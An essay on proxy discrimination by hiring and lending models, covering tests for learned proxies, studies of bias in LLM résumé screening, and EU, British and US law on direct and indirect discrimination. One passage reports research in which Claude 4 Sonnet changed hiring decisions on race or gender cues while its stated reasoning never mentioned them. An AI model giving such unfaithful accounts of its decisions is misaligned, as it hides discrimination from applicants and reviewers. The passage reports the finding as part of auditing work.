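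Weerts and colleagues recommend testing with the same type of model as the one being tested, so that it can find the same patterns. In the earlier example, owning a car and having worked nights identified someone's group only in combination. A method that adds up the evidence from each fact separately would do no better than guessing, but a decision tree, which splits people by one fact and then by the other, would be right every time.

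If the employer's model is a neural network, the expert can also try to predict group membership from its internal activations, the numbers it computes between receiving the inputs and producing a score. Researchers call a small classifier trained for this purpose a probe. A successful probe shows that the network holds the information, but not that the information affects anyone's score. A network that processes CVs may encode that someone played in a women's football league because it encodes most of what is in a CV.

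An average measure of how well a variable predicts a protected characteristic can be low even when the variable predicts it almost perfectly for many people. Weerts and colleagues looked for proxies in a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, using a measure called mutual information. It ranges from 0, when one variable doesn't help predict another, to 1, when each variable fully determines the other. It was only 0.271 for sex and a person's relationship to the householder. But 19,715 of the 19,716 people listed as husbands were men, and 2,328 of the 2,331 listed as wives were women. Husbands and wives make up 45% of the dataset, so this variable reveals the sex of nearly half the people almost perfectly. The average is low because categories such as "own child" contain many people of both sexes.

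In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Nirek Sharma proposes a test meant to find such pockets. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods. The test divides a feature's values into regions, calculates the proportion of people in each region who belong to the protected group, and takes the highest. It flags the feature if that proportion reaches a threshold:

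*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*)

Here *π* is the group's share of the people in the data, and *B* is the required strength of evidence (unrelated to group B). If *B* is 10, the test flags a region when members of the group are at least ten times as likely as other people to fall into it.

The threshold depends on *π* because a fixed threshold would make proxies for small groups harder to flag. If the test flagged only regions where 95% of people belonged to the group, it would require evidence of strength 19 for a group that made up half the data and 614 for a group that made up 3%, so it would seldom flag a proxy for the smaller group.

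To check the test, Sharma generated 10,000 artificial records, with a fifth of the people in the protected group. One feature had a small set of values that occurred mostly among group members. In the strongest version, group members made up 91% of the tenth of records where the feature most strongly indicated membership. The correlation between the feature and group membership was still only 0.02, so an auditor who relied on correlation would have dismissed the feature.

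Sharma applies the test to single inputs, but the arithmetic works equally well for an intermediate number that a model computes. Suppose the employer's model combines job history, address and hobbies into one such number. The expert sorts the 10,000 applicants by this number and divides them into ten regions of 1,000. In the highest region, 880 people are in group B, a share of 0.88. Group B's share of all applicants is 0.4, so with *B* = 10 the threshold is 4 / 4.6, or about 0.87. The region's share exceeds the threshold, so the test flags this learned component.

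The component only just meets the threshold. Sharma also describes a stricter version of the test, which compares the threshold with a cautious lower estimate of the proportion. Here that estimate is about 86%, so the component would not meet the threshold. It would also not meet it if *B* were 19, the value in most of Sharma's illustrations, because the threshold would rise to 93%.

Each organisation sets *B* for itself. Sharma suggests taking reference points from inputs that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, although these differ between demographic groups. An organisation could therefore set *B* just high enough to clear the inputs it most wants to keep. If it published the highest proportion for each input and the group's overall share, outsiders could calculate the strength of the evidence and apply their own threshold.

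Small regions cause false alarms. If the expert divided the applicants into 1,000 regions of ten people, a component unrelated to group membership would have about an 80% chance of producing at least one region with nine or more people from group B, and the test would flag it by accident. Searching hundreds of components, several protected characteristics and many subgroups makes false alarms even more likely. An expert who finds a proxy this way should check it on applicants she did not use in the search.

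The test needs an adjustment if the expert has only estimates of group membership, such as those from BISG. Suppose the estimates average 0.9 for people in group B and 0.1 for everyone else. A region that is really 87% group B will appear to be about 80%, so the expert should lower the threshold to match. This adjustment fails if the feature under test was also used to make the estimates, for example when an auditor uses BISG to test whether postcode is a proxy.

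A rule can also pass Sharma's test and still discriminate unlawfully. The diploma rule in *Griggs*, which gave rise to disparate impact law, was not a close proxy for race. In the schooling figures that the government gave the Supreme Court, white men were 2.7 times as likely as non-white men to have completed twelve years of school, and non-white men were 1.3 times as likely as white men not to have done so. Both figures are below 3, the lowest value of *B* that Sharma uses. An employer therefore cannot rebut an indirect discrimination claim just by finding no close proxy in its model.

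The test also misses proxies spread over many features, a limit that Sharma acknowledges. Each of the five traits in the earlier example carries evidence of strength 1.5. These strengths multiply to about 7.6, and a sixth trait would raise the total to 11.4. Testing the traits one at a time would find no proxy, even with *B* set at 3. The method of Datta and colleagues can detect some combinations because it examines the parts of a program that combine inputs. But it considers one expression at a time, so it can miss many expressions that each have a weak influence and matter only together.

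*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) defines such combinations logically. In its example, the German credit data, no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car, so being single reveals that an applicant is a man, but only among people who want a car loan. Under the paper's definition, the reasons for a decision count as a factor in proxy discrimination if they do not mention the protected characteristic but fit only people who share it. This definition handles combinations, but it requires certainty. If even one woman in the data were both single and borrowing to buy a car, this combination would no longer qualify, although being single would still be very strong evidence that a car loan applicant is a man.

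### Measuring use

To find out whether the model uses what it has learned, the expert has to change something and score the applicants again. This is easy for an ordinary input, such as a gap in a rejected applicant's employment history. She can fill the gap, leave the rest of the form unchanged, and see whether the new score reaches the pass mark.

Combinations of features are harder to change. Weerts and colleagues explain that to test whether a face recognition system uses skin colour, an auditor would need pictures that differ only in skin colour. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a result, may show that the system is sensitive to someone's face, but not whether skin colour is the reason. In a CV, an auditor can easily delete the word "women's", but removing the signs of gender in the writing style is much harder. According to *Gender differences in resume language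 and gender gaps in salary expectations*, writing style provides some of the richest clues to an applicant's gender.

*Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained recruitment tools on gender-biased scores. The tools linked the scores to signs of gender in the text and reproduced the bias when they scored new candidates. When the researchers removed gendered words, the trained tools stopped reproducing the bias, which is good evidence that it depended on those words. The researchers knew which characteristic to look for, but an expert examining a real employer's model may have to guess.

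If the expert has access to the model's workings, she can change a component directly. In the invented case, she sets the flagged component to its average value for all 10,000 applicants and lets the model finish its calculation. She then passes the 3,400 people with the highest new scores, the same number as before. She keeps the number fixed because, with the old pass mark, a general rise or fall in scores could change the gap between the groups.

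| | Group W passes | Group B passes | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2,400 of 6,000 (40%) | 1,000 of 4,000 (25%) | 15 points | 0.63 |
| Component fixed at its average | 2,160 of 6,000 (36%) | 1,240 of 4,000 (31%) | 5 points | 0.86 |

The gap falls by 10 points, which shows that the model uses the component. The remaining 5-point gap is still too large to be due to chance. Earlier, the difference in degrees accounted for 7 points of the original gap, but the expert cannot add those 7 points to the 10 because they may overlap. Fewer people in group B have degrees, so a component that tracks group membership probably also reflects, to some extent, who has a degree.

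The result also depends on how the expert neutralises the component. Tschantz notes that deleting a value, marking it as missing and replacing it with an average can lead to different findings. Holding one component constant may also create combinations that were absent from the training data, and the model's scores for them may be unreliable. She could repeat the test with values taken from randomly chosen applicants, as Datta and colleagues do. If the gap shrinks by a similar amount, her finding is more secure.

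None of this shows why the component predicts good ratings. It might do so only because it tracks group membership, as Prince and Schwarcz require, or it might also capture something useful about applicants' experience. Tschantz describes a method for distinguishing these cases. The expert retrains the model with group membership as an extra input, for the test only, and compares the component's weight in the two versions. If the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the component was mostly standing in for group membership. If it falls only to 0.45, the component predicts ratings mainly for other reasons.

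The comparison can mislead when two inputs carry the same information. Some training methods then split the weight between them, giving each 0.5 where either alone would have had 1. Either input will look like a proxy for the other, depending on which one the auditor adds second. The expert cannot tell from the figures which came first, and would need other knowledge about how the two are related.

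### Language models that screen CVs

A large language model reads a whole CV, so there is no short list of inputs to test. Most researchers have instead changed the name at the top and compared the results. The biggest experiment, which Kim and Eisler rely on, is An, Huang and colleagues' *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), which used about 361,000 CVs. The researchers invented the candidates, assigned their experience, education and skills at random, and chose names that signalled race and gender. Five models scored the CVs from 0 to 100, according to the researchers' own summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025).

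GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men with the same qualifications, white women 0.22 points higher, and Black men 0.30 points lower. These differences are small, but they can change who passes. At a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, they would raise the chance of passing by 1.7 percentage points for Black women and 1.4 for white women, and lower it by 1.4 for Black men.

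An auditor who compared only Black and white candidates would have missed most of the differences among the four groups. If the groups were equal in size, the average scores for Black and white candidates would differ by only 0.07 points, while those for Black women and Black men would differ by 0.68 points.

The direction of the bias varies between studies. In earlier research led by Kyra Wilson and reported by HR Dive, AI tools ranking 550 real CVs favoured names associated with white people 85% of the time and names associated with women 11% of the time. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suspect this comes from developers' efforts to correct bias after the initial training, but say the cause is unclear.

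*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares how often thirteen models answered yes for male and female candidates. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 2.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini showed no measurable difference. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo significantly favoured men, by 1.9 points. An and colleagues had found that it favoured women, but their experiment asked for a score instead of a yes or no, which may explain the contradiction. An employer therefore cannot rely on a published result for its model unless the test closely resembles its own use of the model.

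A test that only swaps men's names for women's can also miss the effect of including a name at all. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes an audit that included CVs without names. One version of Gemini scored an underqualified candidate lower when the CV had a name, whether it was a man's or a woman's. One version of Claude scored a well-qualified candidate higher with either kind of name. These effects are not evidence of sex discrimination, since both sexes got the same treatment, but they show that a model can respond to information that should be irrelevant.

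Developers are also most likely to have addressed names, out of all the clues to race or gender in a résumé. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) reports that recent models show less bias related to explicit signs of gender and race, but significant bias related to educational background remains. This could lead to racial bias if a model treats an applicant's college as a proxy for race.

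In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models use a candidate's college as a proxy for race. They removed the names from real CVs and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, despite instructions not to discriminate.

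This alone does not prove that the models inferred race, because colleges differ in prestige and in other ways. Karvonen and Marks therefore altered the models' internal activations. Using a separate set of artificial examples, they found the average difference between a model's activations for Black and for white people. This gave them a direction, *u*, in the space of activations. As the model read each CV, they moved every activation, *v*, to a neutral midpoint, *b*, along that direction:

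*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

The term *v* · *u* measures how far the activation lies along the direction. The formula replaces that amount with *b* and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, much like the expert's step of fixing the component at its average. The same change was made for gender.

The edit removed most of the bias over colleges, although the researchers had found the direction without using college information. This is strong evidence that the models were treating the college as a sign of race. The direction might also carry other information that correlates with race, but the edit cannot have removed much that the models needed, because their scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

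The same researchers found that simple tests can make a model look less biased than it is. When they gave four open models only CVs and an instruction not to discriminate, the racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points. Adding the name, location and culture of a real company raised the gap for one of them, Mistral Small, to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given a description of Meta's culture and answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed these gaps, but they returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In the open models, the internal edit usually kept the gap below 1 point and always below 2.5.

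This kind of editing does not always work so well. Karvonen and Marks report that when Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed a set of race-related directions from two smaller models, bias fell by only about half, and the edit generalized poorly to differently worded instructions. Karvonen and Marks's own experiments were simpler than real hiring. In most of them, they gave the model no detailed job description, and they compared only Black with white candidates and men with women.

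All the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiments favoured Black and female candidates, so the claimants in such a case would be white or male applicants, whom laws on race and sex discrimination also protect. If they asked why the model had turned them down, the employer might produce the model's written reasons. To see whether such reasons would reveal bias, Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of three commercial models for mentions of race or gender, and had another model search it too, in settings where the outcomes were clearly biased. Neither search found any. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the signs of race or gender changed, without any mention of race or gender in its reasoning. An employer that kept those reasons on file would have a plausible explanation for every rejection, and someone would have to change the name on a CV and run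 the model again to detect the bias.

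## Deciding whether a learned proxy amounts to direct discrimination

The expert has found a component of the employer's model that tracks group membership and lowers group B's pass rate. If group B is an ethnic minority, the rejected applicant could now argue that the employer treated her worse because of her ethnic origin, which would be direct discrimination.

In the EU and Britain, an employer generally cannot justify direct discrimination, even if its model picks good recruits. The exceptions are mainly for age and for jobs that genuinely require someone with a particular characteristic. Weerts and colleagues give the example of *Test-Achats* (2011), in which the ECJ ruled that insurers could not set premiums by sex, even though sex helps predict claims. Whether discrimination is direct or indirect can also affect the remedy. A British tribunal that finds unintentional indirect discrimination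 must consider other remedies before it awards compensation, but it need not do so for direct discrimination.

A model that takes ethnicity as an input and lowers people's scores because of it plainly discriminates directly. It is much less clear how closely another criterion must track ethnicity before a court will treat the two alike.

### Pregnancy, pension age and electricity meters

In 1981 Elisabeth Dekker applied for a job as an instructor at a Dutch training centre for young adults. She told the selection committee she was pregnant, and it still recommended her as the best candidate. The centre turned her down because its insurer would not cover her pay during maternity leave. In *Dekker* (1990), the ECJ held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy. The cost to the centre did not justify the refusal, and it did not matter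 that all the other applicants were women.

The British equivalent is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). A council pool gave free entry to people who had reached state pension age. The rule did not mention sex, but it relied on a pension age that was 60 for women and 65 for men. When Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went swimming, she got in free and he paid 75p. The council wanted to help people on low incomes, not to favour women. By three votes to two, the House of Lords still held that it had discriminated directly, because Mr James would have got in free but for his sex.

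In both cases, the criterion disadvantaged only people of one sex. A criterion based on where people live rarely disadvantages only one group. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, too high for customers to read easily. Elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 metres. The company said it was preventing tampering. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, complained of discrimination.

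The ECJ held that Nikolova could bring a claim because the practice disadvantaged her along with her Roma neighbours. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the discrimination was direct, which it would be if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most of the district's residents. The ECJ saw some evidence of this in the company's use of high meters only in Roma districts and its suggestion, made without producing proof, that Roma customers did most of the tampering.

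A claimant can rely either on a criterion that corresponds exactly to the protected characteristic, as in *James*, or on the reason for using a looser one, as in *CHEZ*. Learned proxies don't fit either argument well, because they seldom match a group exactly and the employer may never have known about them, let alone had a reason for choosing them.

### The Danish housing law

On 18 December 2025, the ECJ's Grand Chamber ruled on a criterion that described the people it targeted only in broad terms. Danish law requires some public housing estates to reduce their share of public family housing to 40% by 2030, usually by selling, demolishing or converting homes. To be selected, an estate must meet at least two of four criteria on employment, education, crime and income, and more than half its residents must be "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" (Atalay, *When Context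 Disappears*, 2026). An estate that meets both conditions for five years becomes a "transformation area" and must make the reduction. An equally poor estate with fewer non-Western residents does not have to.

The CJEU's *Summary of request for preliminary ruling* describes disputes over two estates. In Slagelse, a housing company sued its tenants to make them accept that it had lawfully terminated their leases. In Copenhagen, 11 tenants challenged the ministry's approval of the plan for their estate. As *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* points out, nobody chose individual tenants for eviction based on their origin. The law applied that criterion to the estate, and everyone who lived there faced a higher risk of losing their home.

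The ECJ left it to the Danish court to decide whether the law discriminated, according to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025). The Danish court had to determine whether the criterion treated people differently based on the ethnic origin of most residents, and whether those residents were worse off as a result. If it found no direct discrimination, it had to consider indirect discrimination and whether the law was justified.

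The ECJ did settle several points of interpretation:

- Country of birth or nationality alone cannot establish someone's ethnic origin, which depends on a set of factors.
- A criterion can be inseparably linked to ethnic origin even if it covers people of many different origins.
- A greater risk of eviction can be less favourable treatment.
- Documents from the drafting of a law can help show that it discriminates directly.

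De Vries and Ganty (2026), in *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, add that direct discrimination can also affect people outside the targeted group, as it could in *CHEZ*. They criticise the first point in the list, arguing that in practice people discriminate on the basis of a single feature, such as a surname or nationality, and that a state could escape the ban by choosing one such feature. The Danish criterion did not raise this problem, because it combined people's birthplace, their parents' birthplace and nationality, and a list of Western countries.

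The ECJ's idea of ethnic origin might even help claimants challenging learned proxies, because a mixture of language, schooling, birthplace and address looks more like it than any one of those inputs does. But the Danish parliament chose its criterion openly and left papers explaining why, whereas a model that forms such a mixture in training leaves no comparable record for a court to read.

The 50% in the Danish case should also not be read as the strength of link that a claimant has to show. It was the proportion of non-Western residents that the law itself made decisive, whereas an expert calculated the 88% in the invented case afterwards, for a component that does not mention ethnicity.

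### The Danish Supreme Court's answer

De Vries and Ganty thought the ECJ had left a Danish court little or no room to find that the law did not discriminate directly. Eight months later, the Danish Supreme Court made that finding in a separate case about Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør. The Supreme Court had put its own cases on hold in December 2022 to wait for the ECJ's answer, according to the Eastern High Court (2023), which had asked the ECJ for guidance in the other cases.

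Jyllands-Posten's *Højesteret* (2026) reports that the government put Nøjsomhed on its list of "ghettos" in 2018. In January 2020, the landlord told tenants in seven stairwells that they would have to leave. On 23 November 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a 2022 judgment against the tenants. The court's notice of the ruling, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026), states that the law's use of the "non-Western" criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination.

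The judgment summary that Jyllands-Posten quotes is more limited on indirect discrimination. It says that nothing in the case gave grounds for finding these particular terminations indirectly discriminatory, so that part of the ruling might not stop another tenant with better evidence.

The facts also differed from those before the ECJ, where the estates in Slagelse and Copenhagen were already transformation areas. MiGAZIN's *Dänemarks „Ghetto-Gesetz“* (2026) reports that Nøjsomhed's landlord was trying to keep the estate out of a stricter category. The ruling does not decide the Slagelse and Copenhagen cases, which the ECJ sent back to the Eastern High Court, but that court will find it hard to ignore what the Supreme Court said about the criterion.

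The Danish criterion explicitly referred to origin, yet the country's highest court did not treat it as direct discrimination. A claimant challenging a model has a harder argument to make when the proxy is an unnamed mixture of job history, address and hobbies.

### The argument for direct discrimination by algorithm

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued that under European law a model can discriminate directly even if it does not receive the protected characteristic. Most scholars had assumed that such a model could discriminate only indirectly. US courts usually look for intention or an explicit classification, but the courts in *Dekker* and *James* required neither. If a council can discriminate directly by using pension age without meaning to, as in *James*, an employer that uses a model presumably can too.

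Direct discrimination cases can be divided into two kinds. Discrimination is inherent if the criterion is inextricably linked to the protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex. It is subjective if the characteristic influenced someone's thinking, consciously or not. Subjective discrimination is difficult to apply to a model because judges decide such cases by asking what was going on in a person's mind. A claimant might still allege subjective discrimination by managers whose biased ratings were used to train the model, but she would have to connect those managers' thinking to her own rejection.

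In 2024, the same three scholars and Hilde Weerts turned inherent discrimination into a test. The claimant must show that the model contains a criterion inextricably linked to the characteristic, and that applying it led to worse treatment. These two steps correspond to proxy capacity and proxy use.

For the second step, the criterion must have had a significant influence on the result, though it need not be the only or main cause. It must also be a reason for the treatment and not just part of the background. Weerts and colleagues imagine a women-only gym that dismisses a female employee for stealing from the changing room. She had access to the room because of her sex, but the reason for her dismissal was the theft.

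Courts have been less consistent about the first step. British judges require exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic, though it need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The pool's rule harmed only men aged 60 to 64, so everyone it disadvantaged was a man. The ECJ has been more flexible, holding in *WABE* (2021) that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could be direct religious discrimination because some religions require a head covering. The correspondence there was not exact, since someone could break the same rule by wearing a large political badge.

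Weerts and colleagues think the claimant in each decided case could also say that, but for the protected characteristic, they would have met a criterion they failed, or failed one they met. They conclude that direct discrimination requires a deterministic link between the criterion and the characteristic, while a statistical link is enough for indirect discrimination. They acknowledge that no court has put it this way, and that neither EU nor British courts rely on the "but for" test alone.

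Two findings from Weerts and colleagues' analysis of US census data show why the percentage overlap between a proxy and a protected group cannot determine on its own whether the two are inextricably linked. They consider the category "wife" almost certainly inextricably linked to sex, even though a few of the people recorded as wives were men, because the word refers to sex. All 23 people born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept birth in Laos as an inextricable link. The number is small, and the ECJ held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that one cannot infer a person's ethnic origin from their country of birth.

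A combination of facts can also create the link. Suppose a boys' school began admitting girls in a certain year. Attendance reveals little about a younger graduate's sex, but everyone above a certain age who attended is a man. A model that rewarded this combination would discriminate directly under the test, although neither fact would be enough alone. It is unclear how complicated a combination the courts would accept.

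### Applying the test to the 88% region

Suppose that a high value of the flagged component lowers an applicant's score. Of the 1,000 people in its highest region, the original model passes 100. With the component fixed at its average, it would pass the same 100 and 200 more:

| People in the region | Group B | Group W |
|---|---|---|
| All | 880 | 120 |
| Pass under the original model | 88 | 12 |
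| Would pass only with the component fixed | 176 | 24 |

The 176 people from group B have good evidence that the component influenced their result, because each would have passed without its effect. But the 24 people from group W would also have passed without it, so the people the component disadvantages do not all belong to group B. A British court that insisted on exact correspondence would therefore reject the direct discrimination claim.

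The answer to the "but for" question is less certain. The region contains 22% of group B's applicants and 2% of group W's. If group B's applicants had been as likely to fall into it as group W's, 80 of them would have done so instead of 880. A claimant could therefore argue that ten out of eleven of those 880 applicants were there because of their ethnic origin. That sounds like more than enough in a civil case, where she only has to prove her claim on the balance of probabilities.

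But the calculation holds only if nothing except ethnic origin accounts for the difference. If people in group B are younger on average, and the component partly reflects short job histories, some of them would have had high values whatever their ethnic origin. The figures also do not show whether a particular claimant is among the 800 or the 80. Weerts and colleagues assign this kind of statistical link to indirect discrimination.

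The employer will add that job history is legitimate to consider. That could begin to justify indirect discrimination, but a criterion's usefulness is not in itself a defence to a direct discrimination claim, as insurers learned in *Test-Achats*. The argument helps the employer only if it shows that people end up in the region for reasons unrelated to their origin, so that the link is not inextricable. This is easier to show when the mixture contains more legitimate information.

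If the expert's retraining test showed that the component predicted ratings mainly by standing in for group membership, that would badly weaken a justification. But it would not prove direct discrimination, because under the test of Weerts and colleagues it does not matter whether a proxy really predicts the outcome. For example, a pregnant applicant did not have to prove anything about how well pregnancy predicts performance.

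On these figures, a British court would probably find no direct discrimination. An EU court might be more receptive to the claim, but in *Dekker* and *WABE* a judge could explain the link in a sentence, and nobody can explain it that simply for this mixture. Since the Brexit transition ended, British courts may consider new ECJ rulings but need not follow them, so British and EU law could diverge further.

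The expert should therefore look for a simpler criterion inside the region. Perhaps 150 of the 880 had listed a community association that only members of group B join, and the model lowered their scores for it. Those 150 would have a much stronger claim of direct discrimination than the rest, because a criterion can be inextricably linked to a group even if it picks out only some of its members.

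If the law required a proxy to correspond exactly to a protected group, a single exception would defeat a claim, even if the proxy picked out 999 people from group B and only one from group W. A learned proxy will nearly always pick out a few people from outside the group, so a court that applied this rule literally would excuse even the closest proxies.

### Why the line matters

Treating a close enough correlation as direct discrimination would cause a different problem. Suppose an employer requires firefighters to carry a heavy hose up several flights of stairs, and 95% of the applicants who fail are women. The employer would lose without a chance to show that the job requires this strength. Indirect discrimination law exists so that courts can strike down the diploma rule in *Griggs* and still allow a rule like this one. Any accurate model could also be found directly discriminatory if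 it predicted something that differed greatly between groups.

Regulators have so far been cautious about finding direct discrimination. The Dutch and French equality bodies both treated the Facebook case as indirect discrimination, even though gender itself could be one of the algorithm's inputs.

American courts give intention much more weight. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for state jobs when 97.7% of veterans were men, a far closer link than the 88% in the invented case. The Court held that the law discriminated by sex under the Constitution only if the state had adopted it "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its effect on women.

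*Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993) contrasts with the swimming pool case. A company dismissed a 62-year-old a few weeks before his pension rights took effect. The Court held that years of service are distinct from age, so dismissing someone to avoid paying a pension is not in itself age discrimination, though it could be if the employer was using pension status as a stand-in for age. An American employer that neither knew about a learned proxy nor wanted one would usually defeat a disparate treatment claim.

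Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, traces such disagreements to two questions about discrimination itself. One is whether treating someone worse "because of" their race means that race was a reason the decision-maker had in mind, or that race was a cause of the decision, whether or not anyone realised. Models can use proxies if causes count, but almost never do if only reasons count, since a model has no reasons of its own.

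The other question is why the law protects certain characteristics. Hellman argues that calling a trait a proxy for race should mean that courts ought to treat its use as they would treat the use of race. Whether they should depends on what makes racial discrimination wrong, so a strong correlation between the trait and race isn't enough to decide it.

In her own view, race and sex are protected because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. She counts a trait as a proxy if it is causally connected to race or sex and using it conveys a message similar to that of using race or sex itself. One of her examples is a hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley. People know that Wellesley is a women's college, so excluding its graduates conveys much the same message as excluding women. Lending by zip code is a closer case, because it recalls a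 history of racial exclusion. She does not think a university that favours applicants whose parents did not attend college is using a proxy for race, even if it hopes to admit more Black and Latino students.

By that reasoning, the component in the invented model is probably not a proxy for ethnic origin, because nobody would recognise a certain mixture of job history, address and hobbies as a message about group B. This seems to me the weakest point of the account for learned proxies. The account is most lenient when the proxy is hardest to see, but the applicant loses the job whether or not anyone can see the proxy.

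European courts give some weight to a demeaning message when deciding whether there is direct discrimination, but they do not require one. The ECJ treated offensive and stigmatising language in Danish law as possible evidence of less favourable treatment.

### Pleading both claims

De Vries and Ganty explain that the same treatment cannot be both direct and indirect discrimination on the same ground. A claimant who is unsure which applies can plead both, asking the court to consider indirect discrimination if it rejects the direct claim. The ECJ told the Danish court to consider the two in that order.

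The applicant from group B should always plead indirect discrimination, because she can support it with the pass rates without explaining how the model works. She should add direct discrimination if she can name a criterion or combination of criteria, explain why the people it disadvantages meet it because of their ethnic origin, and show that it significantly influenced her own score. The community association would qualify. The 88% region as a whole probably would not, and a claim that depends on it could take up much of her expert's time for little benefit.

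A claimant may not know enough to choose between claiming direct and indirect discrimination before she has seen the model. If so, she should describe the suspected proxy in her first claim as precisely as she can, because she may need permission to add a direct discrimination claim later, and time limits in employment cases are short.

In the United States she would plead disparate impact, and would add disparate treatment only if she had evidence of intent, such as an email from someone who kept an input in order to exclude group B. Proof that the employer knew about the effect is not enough, as Mobley found when Judge Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. If she does have evidence of intent, the disparate treatment claim is valuable because Title VII does not allow business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination.

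In Europe and Britain, pleading both direct and indirect discrimination also limits what the employer can safely argue. The employer's natural answer to the direct claim is that the component measures experience and only happens to correlate with ethnic origin. If that answer succeeds, the employer will have to prove that the component does measure experience when the court considers whether the model is justified under the indirect claim.

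## Judging whether the model serves a legitimate aim

Once the rejected applicant has shown that the model puts group B at a disadvantage, the employer has to justify using it. The employer must first show that the model serves a legitimate aim or, in the United States, that it is job-related.

Employers rarely lose because their aim is illegitimate. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission advises that an aim should be lawful, non-discriminatory and a real, objective consideration. Hiring people who will do the job well and lending to people who will repay both easily qualify. Proving that a model serves such an aim is harder, because no model is trained on the aim directly.

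### From the aim to the target

A model's target is the outcome it learns to predict. Nobody records whether an employee is good in general, so the developer chooses a measurable substitute.

| Deployer | Aim | Possible target | How they can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Good employees | Supervisors' ratings | Supervisors may underrate some groups |
| Lender | Repaid loans | A missed payment in the first year | Some people pay late but repay in full |
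| Advertising platform | Vacancies that reach suitable people | Clicks | People can click only on what the platform shows them |

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found a serious mismatch between aim and target in American health care. Hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex needs, but the algorithm's target was the cost of a patient's future care. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients referred automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

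The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked only its accuracy would have found little wrong. Accuracy helps achieve an aim only if the target measures that aim well. If a court let the invented employer describe its aim as "accurate prediction of supervisors' ratings", the model would serve that aim almost by definition, because its developers trained it to predict those ratings. The employer should have to name an aim that would make sense to someone who had never heard of the model.

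In *Seldon* (2012), a case about a law firm's compulsory retirement age, the UK Supreme Court accepted that an employer can rely on an aim it did not have in mind when it adopted the rule. An employer that bought a model to save its recruiters' time could therefore defend it to a tribunal as a way to hire better staff. It would still have to show that the model finds better staff, even though someone may have chosen the model's target years earlier because the data were easy to get.

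### Saving money

Many employers buy a screening model mainly because it is cheaper than paying people to read applications. In EU law, that saving alone cannot justify indirect discrimination by the model. In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), two Irish civil servants were placed lower on the pay scale when they returned to full-time work after job-sharing. The ECJ held that an employer cannot justify indirect sex discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more.

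British courts apply the same rule but allow employers some flexibility. In *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020), a probation officer complained that slower pay progression disadvantaged younger staff. The Court of Appeal held that saving money alone is not a legitimate aim, but that an employer's need to live within its means can be. The probation service had adopted the policy under government limits on public-sector pay, and the court upheld a finding that the policy was justified as a short-term measure.

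An employer does not show a legitimate aim by saying that a model is cheaper than recruiters. One that says it cannot afford to have people read 10,000 applications has a better argument. But this justifies only the use of some quick method of sorting applicants. It does not justify lowering the scores of people in group B, unless a version without the learned proxy would cost much more to run.

### The rankings at Albemarle Paper

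*Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975) is the leading American case on what an employer must prove. Albemarle ran a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina. It required people entering its skilled lines of work to pass a non-verbal intelligence test and the Wonderlic, which Duke Power had also used. Black employees sued, and shortly before trial the company hired an industrial psychologist to show that the tests were related to the jobs.

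He spent half a day at the mill and designed a study, which the mill's own staff carried out on 105 employees in ten groups of jobs. Supervisors compared the employees in each group two at a time and said which one did the better job. The company then checked whether the employees supervisors preferred also had higher test scores.

The US Supreme Court held that the study did not prove the tests were job-related, for four reasons:

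- The results were patchy. The non-verbal test was significantly related to the rankings in only three of eight lines of work, and two supposedly interchangeable versions of the Wonderlic often gave different results.
- Nobody could tell what the supervisors had in mind when they decided that one person was better than another.
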